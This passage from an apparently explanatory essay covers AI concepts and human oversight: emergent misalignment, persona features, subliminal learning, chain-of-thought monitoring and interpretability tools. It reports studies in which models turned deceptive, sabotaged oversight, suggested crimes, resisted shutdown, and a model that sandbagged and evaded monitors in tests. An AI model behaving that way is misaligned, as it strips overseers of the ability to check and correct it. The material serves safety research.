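If the model had followed a strict rule, it would have succeeded in the last row too, because a model that had learned to call kayaks "crows" would also have called them birds. The model applied the broader category only when that category's members looked alike. Even with the correct labels, it did better on categories whose members resembled one another. How well the language model handled a category in text made no detectable difference.

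A model of this kind might struggle with concepts that don't rest on resemblance. For example, it might not recognise an apple, a box and a locked room as forbidden things, because they look no more alike than a kayak and a bowl of hummus. The comparison is imperfect, because the kayaks had false labels and the apple would have a true one. The researchers also tried to test whether a model that had learned one spatial relation, "below", could work out another, "above", but they had to give up because the models never learned the training task.

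### Can structure alone pair words with things?

In all these experiments, the training data paired words with scenes. If a learner has a set of words and a set of pictures that nobody has paired, it can measure the distances among the words' vectors and among the pictures' vectors, then look for the pairing that makes the two sets of distances match.

Take three words whose vectors have these distances: dog–wolf 2, dog–car 4 and wolf–car 5. The pictures form three unlabelled groups, A, B and C, and the distances are A–B 2, A–C 4 and B–C 5. There are six ways to pair the words with the groups, but only one makes every distance agree: A is the dog, B is the wolf and C is the car. To compare pairings, we can add up the squared differences:

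E(π) = Σ_{i<j} (X_ij − Y_π(i)π(j))²

X holds the distances between words, Y holds the distances between groups of pictures, and π assigns each word to a group. The right pairing scores 0. If we swap the dog and the wolf, their distances to the car in X no longer match those in Y, and the score is (4 − 5)² + (5 − 4)² = 2.

Suppose the dog and the wolf are both at distance 4 from the car, in words and in pictures. Swapping them also scores 0, so the learner could call every dog a wolf and the distances would not reveal the mistake. If the distances to the car were 4 and 4.1, the swap would score only 0.02, and errors in real measurements could hide a difference that small.

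More objects can break such ties by giving more distances to compare. A bone, for example, would probably be closer to the dog than to the wolf. But more objects also create many more possible pairings, and ten words can be matched to ten pictures in more than 3.6 million ways. Whether structure is enough therefore depends on how closely the distances between real word vectors match those between real picture vectors.

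### Matching without pairs

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or anything else. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, captions and photographs are both shadows of the same world.

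In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tested whether distances between an image encoder's vectors agree closely enough with distances between a language model's vectors to pair words with pictures. For each class, such as cats or trucks, they took the average of the encoder's vectors for photographs and the average of the language model's vectors for short texts naming the class. They then searched for the pairing of image averages with text averages that made the two sets of distances agree best.

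With ten classes, the researchers could check every pairing. Neither network had been given any data on which picture went with which word, yet most combinations of encoder and language model beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The best combinations, which used DINOv2, paired all ten classes correctly.

The researchers also grouped photographs automatically, without using their labels, and matched the centre of each group with a word. The best version named 51.1% of the photographs correctly, again compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers made the task easier by fixing the number of groups at ten and supplying exactly ten words.

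The results for larger sets are harder to interpret. Schnaus and colleagues used the true pairing to pick classes whose distances agreed well, then tested whether their program could recover that pairing. Accuracy was high for small sets and fell as the sets grew. This shows that a program can match some larger sets without being given the pairing, but a learner without the pairing wouldn't know which sets to choose. CLIP's image encoder did best at most sizes, as expected, since it had already learned from captions.

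A few known pairs would make the task much easier. In the example with the dog and the wolf, pointing at group A and saying "dog" would rule out the swap. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study by Aho and colleagues in which a simulated learner had to match two new words with two new pictures by comparing them with pairs it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and 90% with 83, where chance was 50%. Learning the pairs in roughly the order that children learn words worked better than a random order. Pointing is an index in Peirce's sense, so the matching in this case relies mostly on a few indices combined with a lot of structure.

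### How far does the agreement go?

Several re-examinations in 2026 found that the evidence for convergence was weaker than it had seemed. Huh and colleagues had used 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten pictures with the closest vectors, then did the same for its caption, and counted how many items appeared on both lists. With k neighbours per list, the score for item i is:

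s_i = |A_k(i) ∩ B_k(i)| / k

A_k(i) is the set of nearest pictures and B_k(i) is the set of nearest captions. A score of 1 means the two sets are the same, and 0 means they share no items.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that 1,024 items are too few. In a set that small, a photograph of a car may have only a handful of other vehicles as possible neighbors, so almost any competent network will pick the same ones. With millions of pictures, a vision encoder can reasonably pick a car in the same pose, while a language model can just as reasonably pick a caption about a different car of the same make.

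Their results support this. With DINOv2 and a language model called OpenLlama, the average score was 0.135 for 1,024 items, so the lists of ten shared between one and two items on average. With 15 million items, it was 0.008, or one shared item for about every twelve pictures. This is still some 800 times what chance would produce, so the agreement is real. But it doesn't look like convergence, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the researchers lengthened the lists to 1% of all items, so that they grew with the collection, agreement between pictures and text stayed stable, which shows that the two kinds of model agree about which region an item belongs to but much less about its closest neighbours.

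Longer captions only partly closed the gap. Agreement improved until the captions reached 100 to 250 words and then levelled off, so the problem is not just that captions leave things out. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and images share coarse structure but organise the details differently. One of their ImageNet results doesn't fit this neatly, because text and image models agreed more about which photographs within a single class were most alike than about the ordering of the whole collection. Within a class, their agreement reached 77% to 85% of the level that two vision models reached with each other, compared with 51% to 58% for the whole collection.

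Other researchers question the measures themselves. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) report that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but significant agreement about which items are near each other remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that with about 1,000 items, even "nearby" items are only loosely related.

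Huh and colleagues also reported that stronger language models agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that this trend levelled off for recent models on tests of reasoning and knowledge. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues attribute much of the levelling-off to poor captions. They compared 21 language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with how well each model agreed with a vision encoder. The correlation was 0.46 for short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so clarity seems to matter more than length. Scores on a mathematics test showed no significant correlation with agreement.

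This supports part of the trend, but it doesn't resolve the objection about scale, because Herbst and colleagues also used samples of 1,024 items. Even with good captions, a text model paired with an image model scored just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

These studies bear on relational grounding, particularly on whether relations among words mirror relations among things. The match appears good for broad categories and poor for finer distinctions, though this evidence relies on pictures, which are only a partial record of things. Even perfect agreement would not prove that networks had discovered the basic structure of reality. Ramidi and Scharp point out that all the data come from humans on Earth, so shared structure may reflect our senses, habits and surroundings.

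### Links from stories and customs

The networks in these experiments learned mostly about things that people can photograph. Wu and colleagues' test includes the noun "money", which depends on custom, but a network can pass by linking the spoken word with a coin in the scene, without having learned what people do with money. Schnaus and colleagues doubt that their method could work for a concept such as freedom of speech, which appears in text but has no obvious counterpart in pictures.

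Stories could even make blind matching harder. A language model may place "apple" fairly close to "Eve", but images give a vision encoder no basis for doing so. Every link that exists only in text creates a distance that the images don't reproduce. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes that the existing agreement between text and image models comes from how networks encode which objects have which attributes. If this is right, the models mainly share attribute similarity in Gentner's sense, the kind that matters least for Eve's apple.

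Wu and colleagues' method could easily be extended to roles. A child would hand her mother an apple in one scene, and the mother would hand it to the child in another. The words would be the same in both scenes, but the person who should say "thank you" would change. Researchers would measure how much less surprising "thank you" was from the recipient than from the giver, then repeat the test with objects that never changed hands in the training data. If the difference remained, the network would have connected a phrase with a role in a scene. A version with real images would probably need video, because a photograph of two people holding an apple doesn't show which of them is giving it.

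## Why do a model's concepts matter for human oversight?

Anyone who supervises an AI system sees what it does in some cases and has to predict what it will do in others. The right prediction depends on which concept the system is using, and several concepts usually fit the cases seen so far. In a small example, two of Li and Webb's networks could score equally well on the ABA puzzles until the experimenters exchanged the roles.

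Suppose a law firm tells an AI assistant not to reveal confidential files. In the examples the assistant trained on, every confidential file has a stamp, sits in a locked folder, has a lawyer's name at the top, and contains information that a client supplied in trust. The other files have none of these four features. The assistant may have learned to refuse whenever a file has the stamp, whenever it has both the stamp and the lawyer's name, or whenever a client supplied the information in trust. Any rule that requires one or more of these features fits the examples, which makes 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible rules, even ignoring more complicated ones.

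The supervisor can narrow these down with a file that lacks the stamp but has the other three features. If the assistant still refuses, the stamp isn't part of its rule, and seven rules remain. Three more tests of this kind would identify the rule. But the supervisor can only test features that somebody has thought of. If every confidential file in training was also more than ten pages long, the assistant could pass all four tests and still reveal a two-page letter.

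### Why roles are harder to guess

If a system reacts to pictures of a strawberry, a fire engine and a stop sign, a supervisor will guess that it picks out red things, and can test the guess with a picture of a red hat. Such guesses can be wrong, as with the network whose "animal" dimension also covered cages, but the supervisor can at least see what the objects in the pictures have in common.

Suppose the system reacts to an apple, a wooden horse and a shirt. Someone who knows Snow White, the fall of Troy and the death of Hercules may notice that each is a gift that harms whoever accepts it. All three are also famous objects from old stories, and all have something deadly hidden in them. Of these descriptions, only "famous object from an old story" fits King Arthur's sword, and it doesn't fit a free computer program with a virus in it.

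An object has more or less one appearance, but it can play many roles and belong to many stories, so there are more rules to consider. A supervisor who doesn't know the stories won't think of the right rule. Gentner and Kurtz found that people list fewer examples of role categories than of ordinary ones, so test cases are also harder to invent. To test this argument directly, researchers could ask people to predict the behaviour of some systems trained on visual rules and others trained on roles.

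### From insecure code to villains

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered that training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour almost everywhere. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, which means that they gave the finished model further training on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and even talked of taking over the world. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. (A misaligned system is, roughly, one that pursues harmful ends its developers did not intend.)

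How often this happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in two controls, one where the training code was secure and one where it was insecure but framed as educational. The educational code still had security holes, but only in the original version did the assistant pass them to an unsuspecting user. The harmful behaviour therefore seems to have generalised from how the assistant treated the user, rather than from the code itself.

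Researchers at OpenAI then looked for the cause inside the model (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They first showed that the training data need not involve code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health and car maintenance, and each set made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

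Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal states before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that splits each state into many *features*. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and then the ten of those that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of these was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its vector to the original GPT-4o's internal states made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' states made harmful answers much rarer.

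Researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. A malicious character is more likely to give an answer with a security hole, so fine-tuning on such answers would have strengthened that character and its other tendencies. Hiding a flaw in a program and robbing a bank don't resemble each other, but they are connected because the same sort of person does both in stories.

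Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering well-behaved models with a single feature made as many as 62% of their answers misaligned. The researchers traced the features to a collection of a million web documents, where they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

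Stories about AI may have a similar influence. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models from scratch with different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

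Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn this idea into a general account of AI assistants, in which a model first learns to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects persona-based explanations and treats emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation, which researchers can predict from how the original model represents the data. Similarly, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal states on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

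This dispute matters less to a supervisor than it might seem, because on either account the spread depends on connections the original model had already made, and nobody can see those by reading the fine-tuning examples.

Emergent misalignment is also less common than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared after a model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven training runs that became misaligned, stopping earlier would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is also very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

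### Bird names and country music

The effects of training can spread in this way even when the examples contain nothing harmful. In another study from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds, and the models began to answer other questions as if they were living in the nineteenth century. A nineteenth-century writer would have used the old names and believed it was the nineteenth century, although a bird name doesn't resemble a belief about the date.

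In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) later tested for the same behaviour with 81 questions about the present day, such as where most people buy their food. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, scored zero before fine-tuning. An automated search, designed to avoid giveaway words such as "Victorian", found hundreds of small training sets that made it answer as if from the past. The same effect appeared in all five other models they tried for 85% of these sets.

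Some links depend on a particular culture. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 100 answers about musical taste, written in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who prefers country music. When asked open questions about groups of people, such as "What do you think about transgender people?", the model gave extreme answers 51% of the time, versus 0% for the original model. A version trained on 200 measured, factually defensible answers about right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time.

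Training on left-leaning economics moved most answers the other way, while answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. The balanced economics answers were a weaker control because they also moved the model somewhat to the right. The music answers conveyed a whole personality, so they don't isolate the effect of liking country music. Still, nothing about a guitar implies a view on criminal justice, and a supervisor from a country where this music has no political associations would have little reason to expect the result.

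Ye and colleagues also measured how well experts can predict such effects. Their search covered eight behaviours, from recommending an academic career to resisting shutdown, and produced 6,575 training sets, each with about 150 questions and answers. One set contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on the answers responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

In a test with 64 of these sets, machine-learning researchers chose which of the eight behaviours each set would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, because many sets caused several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. When only the intended behaviour counted, they were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

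An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86% on the first measure and 57% on the second, so supervisors may be able to use AI systems to forecast the effects of training. The 86% somewhat overstates the model's ability, because when it missed the intended behaviour it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the sets also caused.

These figures don't show how predictable ordinary training is, because the search favoured sets whose effects were hard to guess. The effects were also often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. But developers have met the problem in practice. Ye and colleagues report that data meant to teach Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 business skills turned out, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest.

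### A preference hidden in numbers

People can understand the connection between old bird names and the nineteenth century once they know the result, but nobody can see a connection in *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025.

In the experiment, researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the student sometimes picks up the teacher's preference and names the cat as its favourite animal. In the original experiments, a filter discarded between 23% and 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), so stray words about cats are unlikely to explain this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*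 (2026) uses the same design with 10,000 filtered examples per student and 50 questions about preferences.

The cause is still disputed. One proposal is that the instruction to love cats acts like a vector added to the teacher's internal states, and that training on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. Another is that the effect is an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how the weights can change. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that it can transfer between different models if the questions cover many subjects.

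In Peirce's terms, the numbers are an index of the teacher, because its preference for cats affected which numbers it produced. But people can't read this index. A supervisor who understood every concept in the training data still wouldn't foresee the student's new preference, because the data contain only numbers.

Testing the student for the teacher's preference may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with 30 colours, in which students often acquired a preference related to the teacher's. If the teacher preferred emerald, a test for that preference alone could miss a student that preferred a similar colour.

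### When an instruction means something else to the model

When the lawyers tell their assistant to protect confidential files, they mean to protect information that clients gave in trust. If the assistant has learned a rule about stamps, it can follow the instruction as it interprets it and still reveal a client's secret. Explaining the instruction in more detail helps only if the assistant applies the words in the explanation as the lawyers do.

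Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested how well a value's description predicts the wider effects of training a model on that value. From Anthropic's document on how it wants its models to behave, they took 66 values. They fine-tuned copies of four models on 49 of these, one value per copy, and measured how the training changed each copy's behaviour on the rest. The tests were invented situations in which two values supported different actions.

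If a is a model's score for following a value before training, and a′ its score afterwards, the effect is:

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and G = (a′ − a) / a if a′ < a

For example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so G is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

The similarity of two values' descriptions barely predicted whether training a model on one would also strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity of the model's internal states when it applied the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45 out of an achievable maximum of about 0.89. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, which most people would not consider part of empathy.

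The 0.05 comes from a program that compares sentences, and a thoughtful person might predict more from the same descriptions. The study also doesn't identify which concept a model used in place of the intended one. But it gives developers a reason to check what a model has learned from a value, even if they wrote it down clearly.

### Can people supervise a system without reading its concepts?

A concept can be legible without a complete definition, as long as people can predict how the system will apply it. Most people couldn't define "confidential" or "bribe" well enough to settle every case, yet employers can supervise them without looking inside their heads. Colleagues can usually predict how one another will apply such words because they learned them in similar ways. It is risky to assume the same of an AI system, because training on material about birds can make one start answering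 as if it were in another century.

If Marks and colleagues are right, some knowledge of people does apply to models. A supervisor could ask what kind of character would give the answers in a training set, and what else that character would do. Graham and colleagues found an even simpler method. They put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt, and its answers shifted in the same direction as after fine-tuning, but by less.

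Behavioural tests may also be enough if training spreads in a regular way. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed nearly the same line for all the models:

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

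Here p_trained is the rate on the subject of the training, p_other is the rate on another subject, and Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on the bell curve. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects. Once researchers have estimated α and β from a few models, they can predict how often a new model will give unsafe advice about home repairs without knowing what connects the two subjects inside the model.

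The fit was very good within the data (R² of at least 0.9 for every pair of subjects, where 1 is perfect). It was weaker when the researchers predicted the unsafe answers of a model they had left out, with a median R² of 0.67. People also have to choose which subjects to measure, and they would have discovered the effect of the bird names this way only if they had thought to ask the model about the date.

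Tests can also miss changes in the behaviour they are meant to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that a low overall rate of misalignment can conceal large shifts in particular behaviours. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on coding problems. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. Its toxic-persona feature had become more active. This feature also became more active when just 5% of a training set was bad, while the test still detected no misalignment.

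This is the best evidence here that looking inside a model can warn a supervisor earlier than watching its behaviour can. But Wang and colleagues found the feature by studying a kind of misbehaviour they knew about, and an unfamiliar kind would be harder to find.

Supervisors may not need to foresee every problem if they can repair the damage easily. After training on insecure code made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of the misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* also found very fast repairs at first, but traced them largely to differences in the length of the training answers. After correcting for length, it found that further training could make the models misaligned again.

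Containment relies even less on prediction. An assistant without network access can't email a client's file to anyone, however it understands "confidential". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists precautions that include stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and safety tests that can block its use inside the company.

A useful assistant needs some access, and someone has to tell it what it may do with that access. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its "authorized scope". Whether an action is authorised depends on who gave permission for what, so authorisation is a concept about roles. The same command to delete a file can be authorised for one person and forbidden for another.

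Supervisors can also read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving bad answers, its chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. In such cases, a supervisor could learn which character the model was playing without examining its internal states. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", and the company says the monitoring has helped reduce misbehaviour.

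Monitoring a model through its written reasoning has since become harder. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

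These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. So a model can behave better on average while becoming harder to check. Supervisors then have to rely more on the model behaving as well in untested cases as it does on average.

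Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it wants to keep written reasoning monitorable, but that developers also need ways to audit models without relying on it.

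## How can people read the concepts a model has learned?

Inside a model, a concept is a pattern in a list of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at the list whether it stands for a fruit or a gift. Researchers have several ways to connect these lists, which they usually call *activations*, with concepts people can name. The methods differ in how much they show. Information can be present in a model without affecting what it does, and a fluent English description of an activation can be wrong.

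### What a probe can find

Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether a model registers that an apple is a gift. She could collect stories in which somebody gives an apple away and stories in which somebody sells, drops or eats one, and record the model's running vector at the word "apple" in each. A *linear probe* is a small classifier trained on such vectors. For each vector h, it calculates a probability:

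P(gift) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probability is high for gifts and low for everything else. The weights define a *direction* in the model's vector space, and w · h measures how far an activation h extends along it. If the probe also works on new stories, the vectors contain the information in a simple form, though the model may never use it.

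In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) proposed a stricter standard based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts. They made pictures of 18 invented kinds of thing with names such as "dax", each combining a layout, a shape and a clean or fuzzy outline. Five image networks turned the pictures into vectors, linear probes detected the separate properties, and another linear classifier chose the name. To remove a property such as layout, they deleted from the vectors the direction that best separated its values. The last column of the table adapts their four tests to the apple.

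| Test | What it requires | Result for the image networks | Equivalent for a gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The name follows the relevant features of the picture | Passed, with about 98% accuracy | The model expects thanks if a pupil gives an apple, but not if she steals one |
| Token of a type | One probe works in new combinations | Largely passed | A probe trained on apples also detects a scarf that somebody gives |
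| Modular | Removing one property leaves the others readable | Largely passed | Removing "gift" leaves "apple" intact |
| Causal | Removing a property removes the behaviour that depends on it | Failed | Removing "gift" stops the model from expecting thanks |

("Grounded" here describes behaviour: the names have to follow what is in the picture.)

All five networks failed the causal test. After the researchers removed layout, the probe could no longer detect it, but the classifier still distinguished kinds that differed only in layout, so it must have relied on something else in the vector. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may have stored "dax" as a unit of its own, alongside its parts. They also say their removal method could be at fault, because it deleted only one direction at a time, and deleting more directions damaged every property. Under either explanation, the probe's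 success did not show what the names depended on.

### Splitting an activation into features

A probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), the tool that Wang and colleagues used to find persona features, learns its own list of directions from a large collection of activations. It has to rebuild each activation h from as few of them as possible:

ĥ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

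Each d_i is a learned direction of length 1, and f_i, which is never negative, is the amount of that direction in the activation. A typical version minimises this loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises using many directions, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The list usually contains far more directions than the activation has numbers, because researchers think networks fit many overlapping concepts into one space. Each direction, together with its amount, is called a *feature*.

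The loss does not require a feature to match a human concept. In a toy space with two directions, (1, 0) for "apple" and (0, 1) for "gift", an apple that somebody gives away might have the activation (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild this activation from 3 units of "apple" and 4 of "gift", with a sparsity penalty of 7λ. If the SAE also learns a direction (0.6, 0.8) for "apple as a gift", it can rebuild the same activation from 5 units of that direction with a penalty of only 5λ, so training favours the narrower feature.

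This arithmetic leads to two well-known problems. In *feature splitting*, a larger SAE breaks a general feature such as "gift" into narrower ones for apples as gifts and scarves as gifts. In *feature absorption*, the general feature remains but fails to activate in cases covered by a narrower one. David Chanin and colleagues described this in 2024 with a feature that seemed to mark words beginning with S but did not respond to "short", which had its own feature. A supervisor who watched only the "gift" feature could therefore miss every apple given as a gift.

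SAEs also had disappointing results on practical tasks. In 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than linear probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful request, and the team gave SAEs a lower priority. Work on SAEs continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new variant. But a probe is often the better choice for a concept the supervisor can already name and give examples of. SAEs are mainly useful for suggesting concepts that nobody had thought of.

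### One feature, four labels

The features an SAE produces have no labels. To label one, a person or a language model reads the texts in which the feature is most active and writes down what they have in common. Researchers can then check how well the label predicts the feature's activity in other texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that researchers cannot use this check to distinguish a label that captures what the feature does from one that captures something correlated with it. A label that captures only a correlate may stop predicting the feature's activity when the texts change.

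A feature might be most active at the word "apple" in a retelling of Genesis, in *Snow White*, and in a story about a pupil and her teacher. The obvious label is "fruit", but "gift" also fits, because Eve gives the fruit to Adam, the queen gives hers to Snow White, and the pupil gives hers to the teacher. "Famous apple" fits too, since the teacher's apple is a stock image, and so does "temptation" if the pupil hopes for a better mark. More stories like these would fit all four labels, so the supervisor needs texts that fit some of the labels but not others.

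| New text | Fruit | Temptation | Gift | Famous apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grocer weighs some pears | Active | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| A dieter stares at a chocolate cake | Silent | Active | Silent | Silent |
| A man knits a scarf and hands it to his sister | Silent | Silent | Active | Silent |
| Newton watches an apple fall | Active | Silent | Silent | Active |

Each label predicts a different column. If the feature does not activate on any of the four texts, it may represent a combination, such as an apple that somebody gives away. The supervisor could test this with a text in which a neighbour hands over a bag of ordinary apples.

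The text about the scarf deliberately avoids the words "gift" and "present". A feature for the *topic* of gifts might be active in a sentence about a gift shop's opening hours, where nobody gives anything. A feature for the *role* of gift should be inactive in that sentence and active on the scarf, but not on the brother, who is the giver. It should also be inactive if the sister steals the scarf.

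### Do the strongest examples hide roles?

Labels based on the strongest examples may favour shared appearance or topic over shared role, because a role occurs most often in its usual setting. The strongest examples of a gift feature might nearly all come from birthdays, and "birthday" would then describe them well. Labellers may also notice the topic first, as Goldwater and Markman's participants did when they matched the lock with the key. A wrong label can still be convincing. For example, the "animal" dimension in Mahner and colleagues' study also covered cages.

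There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Comparing items helped Goldwater and Markman's participants notice roles, and a labeller who reads twenty strong examples side by side is making the same kind of comparison. Nguyen and colleagues found that captions for groups of pictures were more abstract than captions for single pictures. Wang and colleagues used a feature's strongest examples to label it "toxic persona", which describes a type of character rather than a topic.

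None of these studies compared labels for roles with labels for topics, so the hypothesis remains open. Researchers could test it on small networks in which a role swap has already identified the direction for a role. One group of labellers would see the texts that activate the direction most strongly, and another would see pairs of texts with the same words but different roles. If the first group named the topic much more often than the second, the problem would lie in the labelling method. Including some texts that activate the direction weakly might also help, since the weaker examples showed the link between CLIP's unit for Donald Trump and his associates.

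### Changing a direction

A causal intervention can show whether a model uses a feature. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the labels had been wrong, the replacement probably would not have produced that answer.

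The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate Claude but easier to analyze. The researchers observed the result in Claude itself, so the test is partly independent of the substitute. But tracing how the model gets from question to answer takes a lot of human work for each prompt, so developers cannot do it for most of what a model writes.

An intervention can also fail to settle which label fits a feature. If removing the apple feature made a model stop expecting the teacher to say "thank you", the feature would clearly matter, but it might stand for gifts or recall the stock scene with the teacher. Removing it from the story about the scarf would help to decide between the two. A supervisor needs interventions to show that the model uses the feature and well-chosen texts to show what it stands for.

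### Asking a second model to describe the first

Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in words. An *activation oracle* takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a common version. The program rescales the other model's activation h and adds it to the oracle's own running vector r, at a place that the prompt reserves for it:

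r ← r + s ‖r‖ h / ‖h‖

Here s sets the strength and is normally 1. The oracle learns from about a million activations paired with correct answers, such as the contents of the system prompt.

A game with secret words provides a clear measure of an oracle's accuracy. Researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about one word without ever writing it, and the oracle has to name the word. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on 20 words, and the oracles were right between 17% and 65% of the time. Their stated confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. One oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one, and its average stated confidence was higher when it was wrong.

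Two other measures worked better. When the researchers asked the same question twenty times, the share of matching answers was a reasonable guide to accuracy. When they gave the oracle the list of 20 words and had it score each one, accuracy rose for every oracle and more than doubled for one. A supervisor with four rival labels for the apple feature could also have an oracle score each label, but the scores would add up to 100% even if none of the labels was right.

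### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

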